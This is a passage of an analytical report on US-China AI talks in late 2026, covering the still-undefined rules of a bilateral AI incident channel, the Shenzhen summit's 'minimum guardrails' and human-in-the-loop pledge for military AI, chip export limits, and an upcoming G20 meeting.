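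The channel still lacked basic rules in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In September, Wang reported that the two sides had not agreed on who would decide whether an incident was a serious threat to national security. A state that suspected sabotage could use the channel to ask for an explanation, but its rival could deny everything. A government would also be especially reluctant to report an accident that exposed a weakness in its most advanced project.

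Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise could prevent some accidents, but with or without it, human leaders would decide whether to launch a preventive attack.

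Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argues that American companies must keep their technological lead. The two governments are therefore trying to reduce misunderstandings while the US works to preserve a lead that China might fear. Bessent's account of the summit did not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, so it is unclear whether the November session took place or the channel is working.

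Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreement there on who answers the channel and which incidents each side must report would be more useful in a crisis than another general statement about guardrails.
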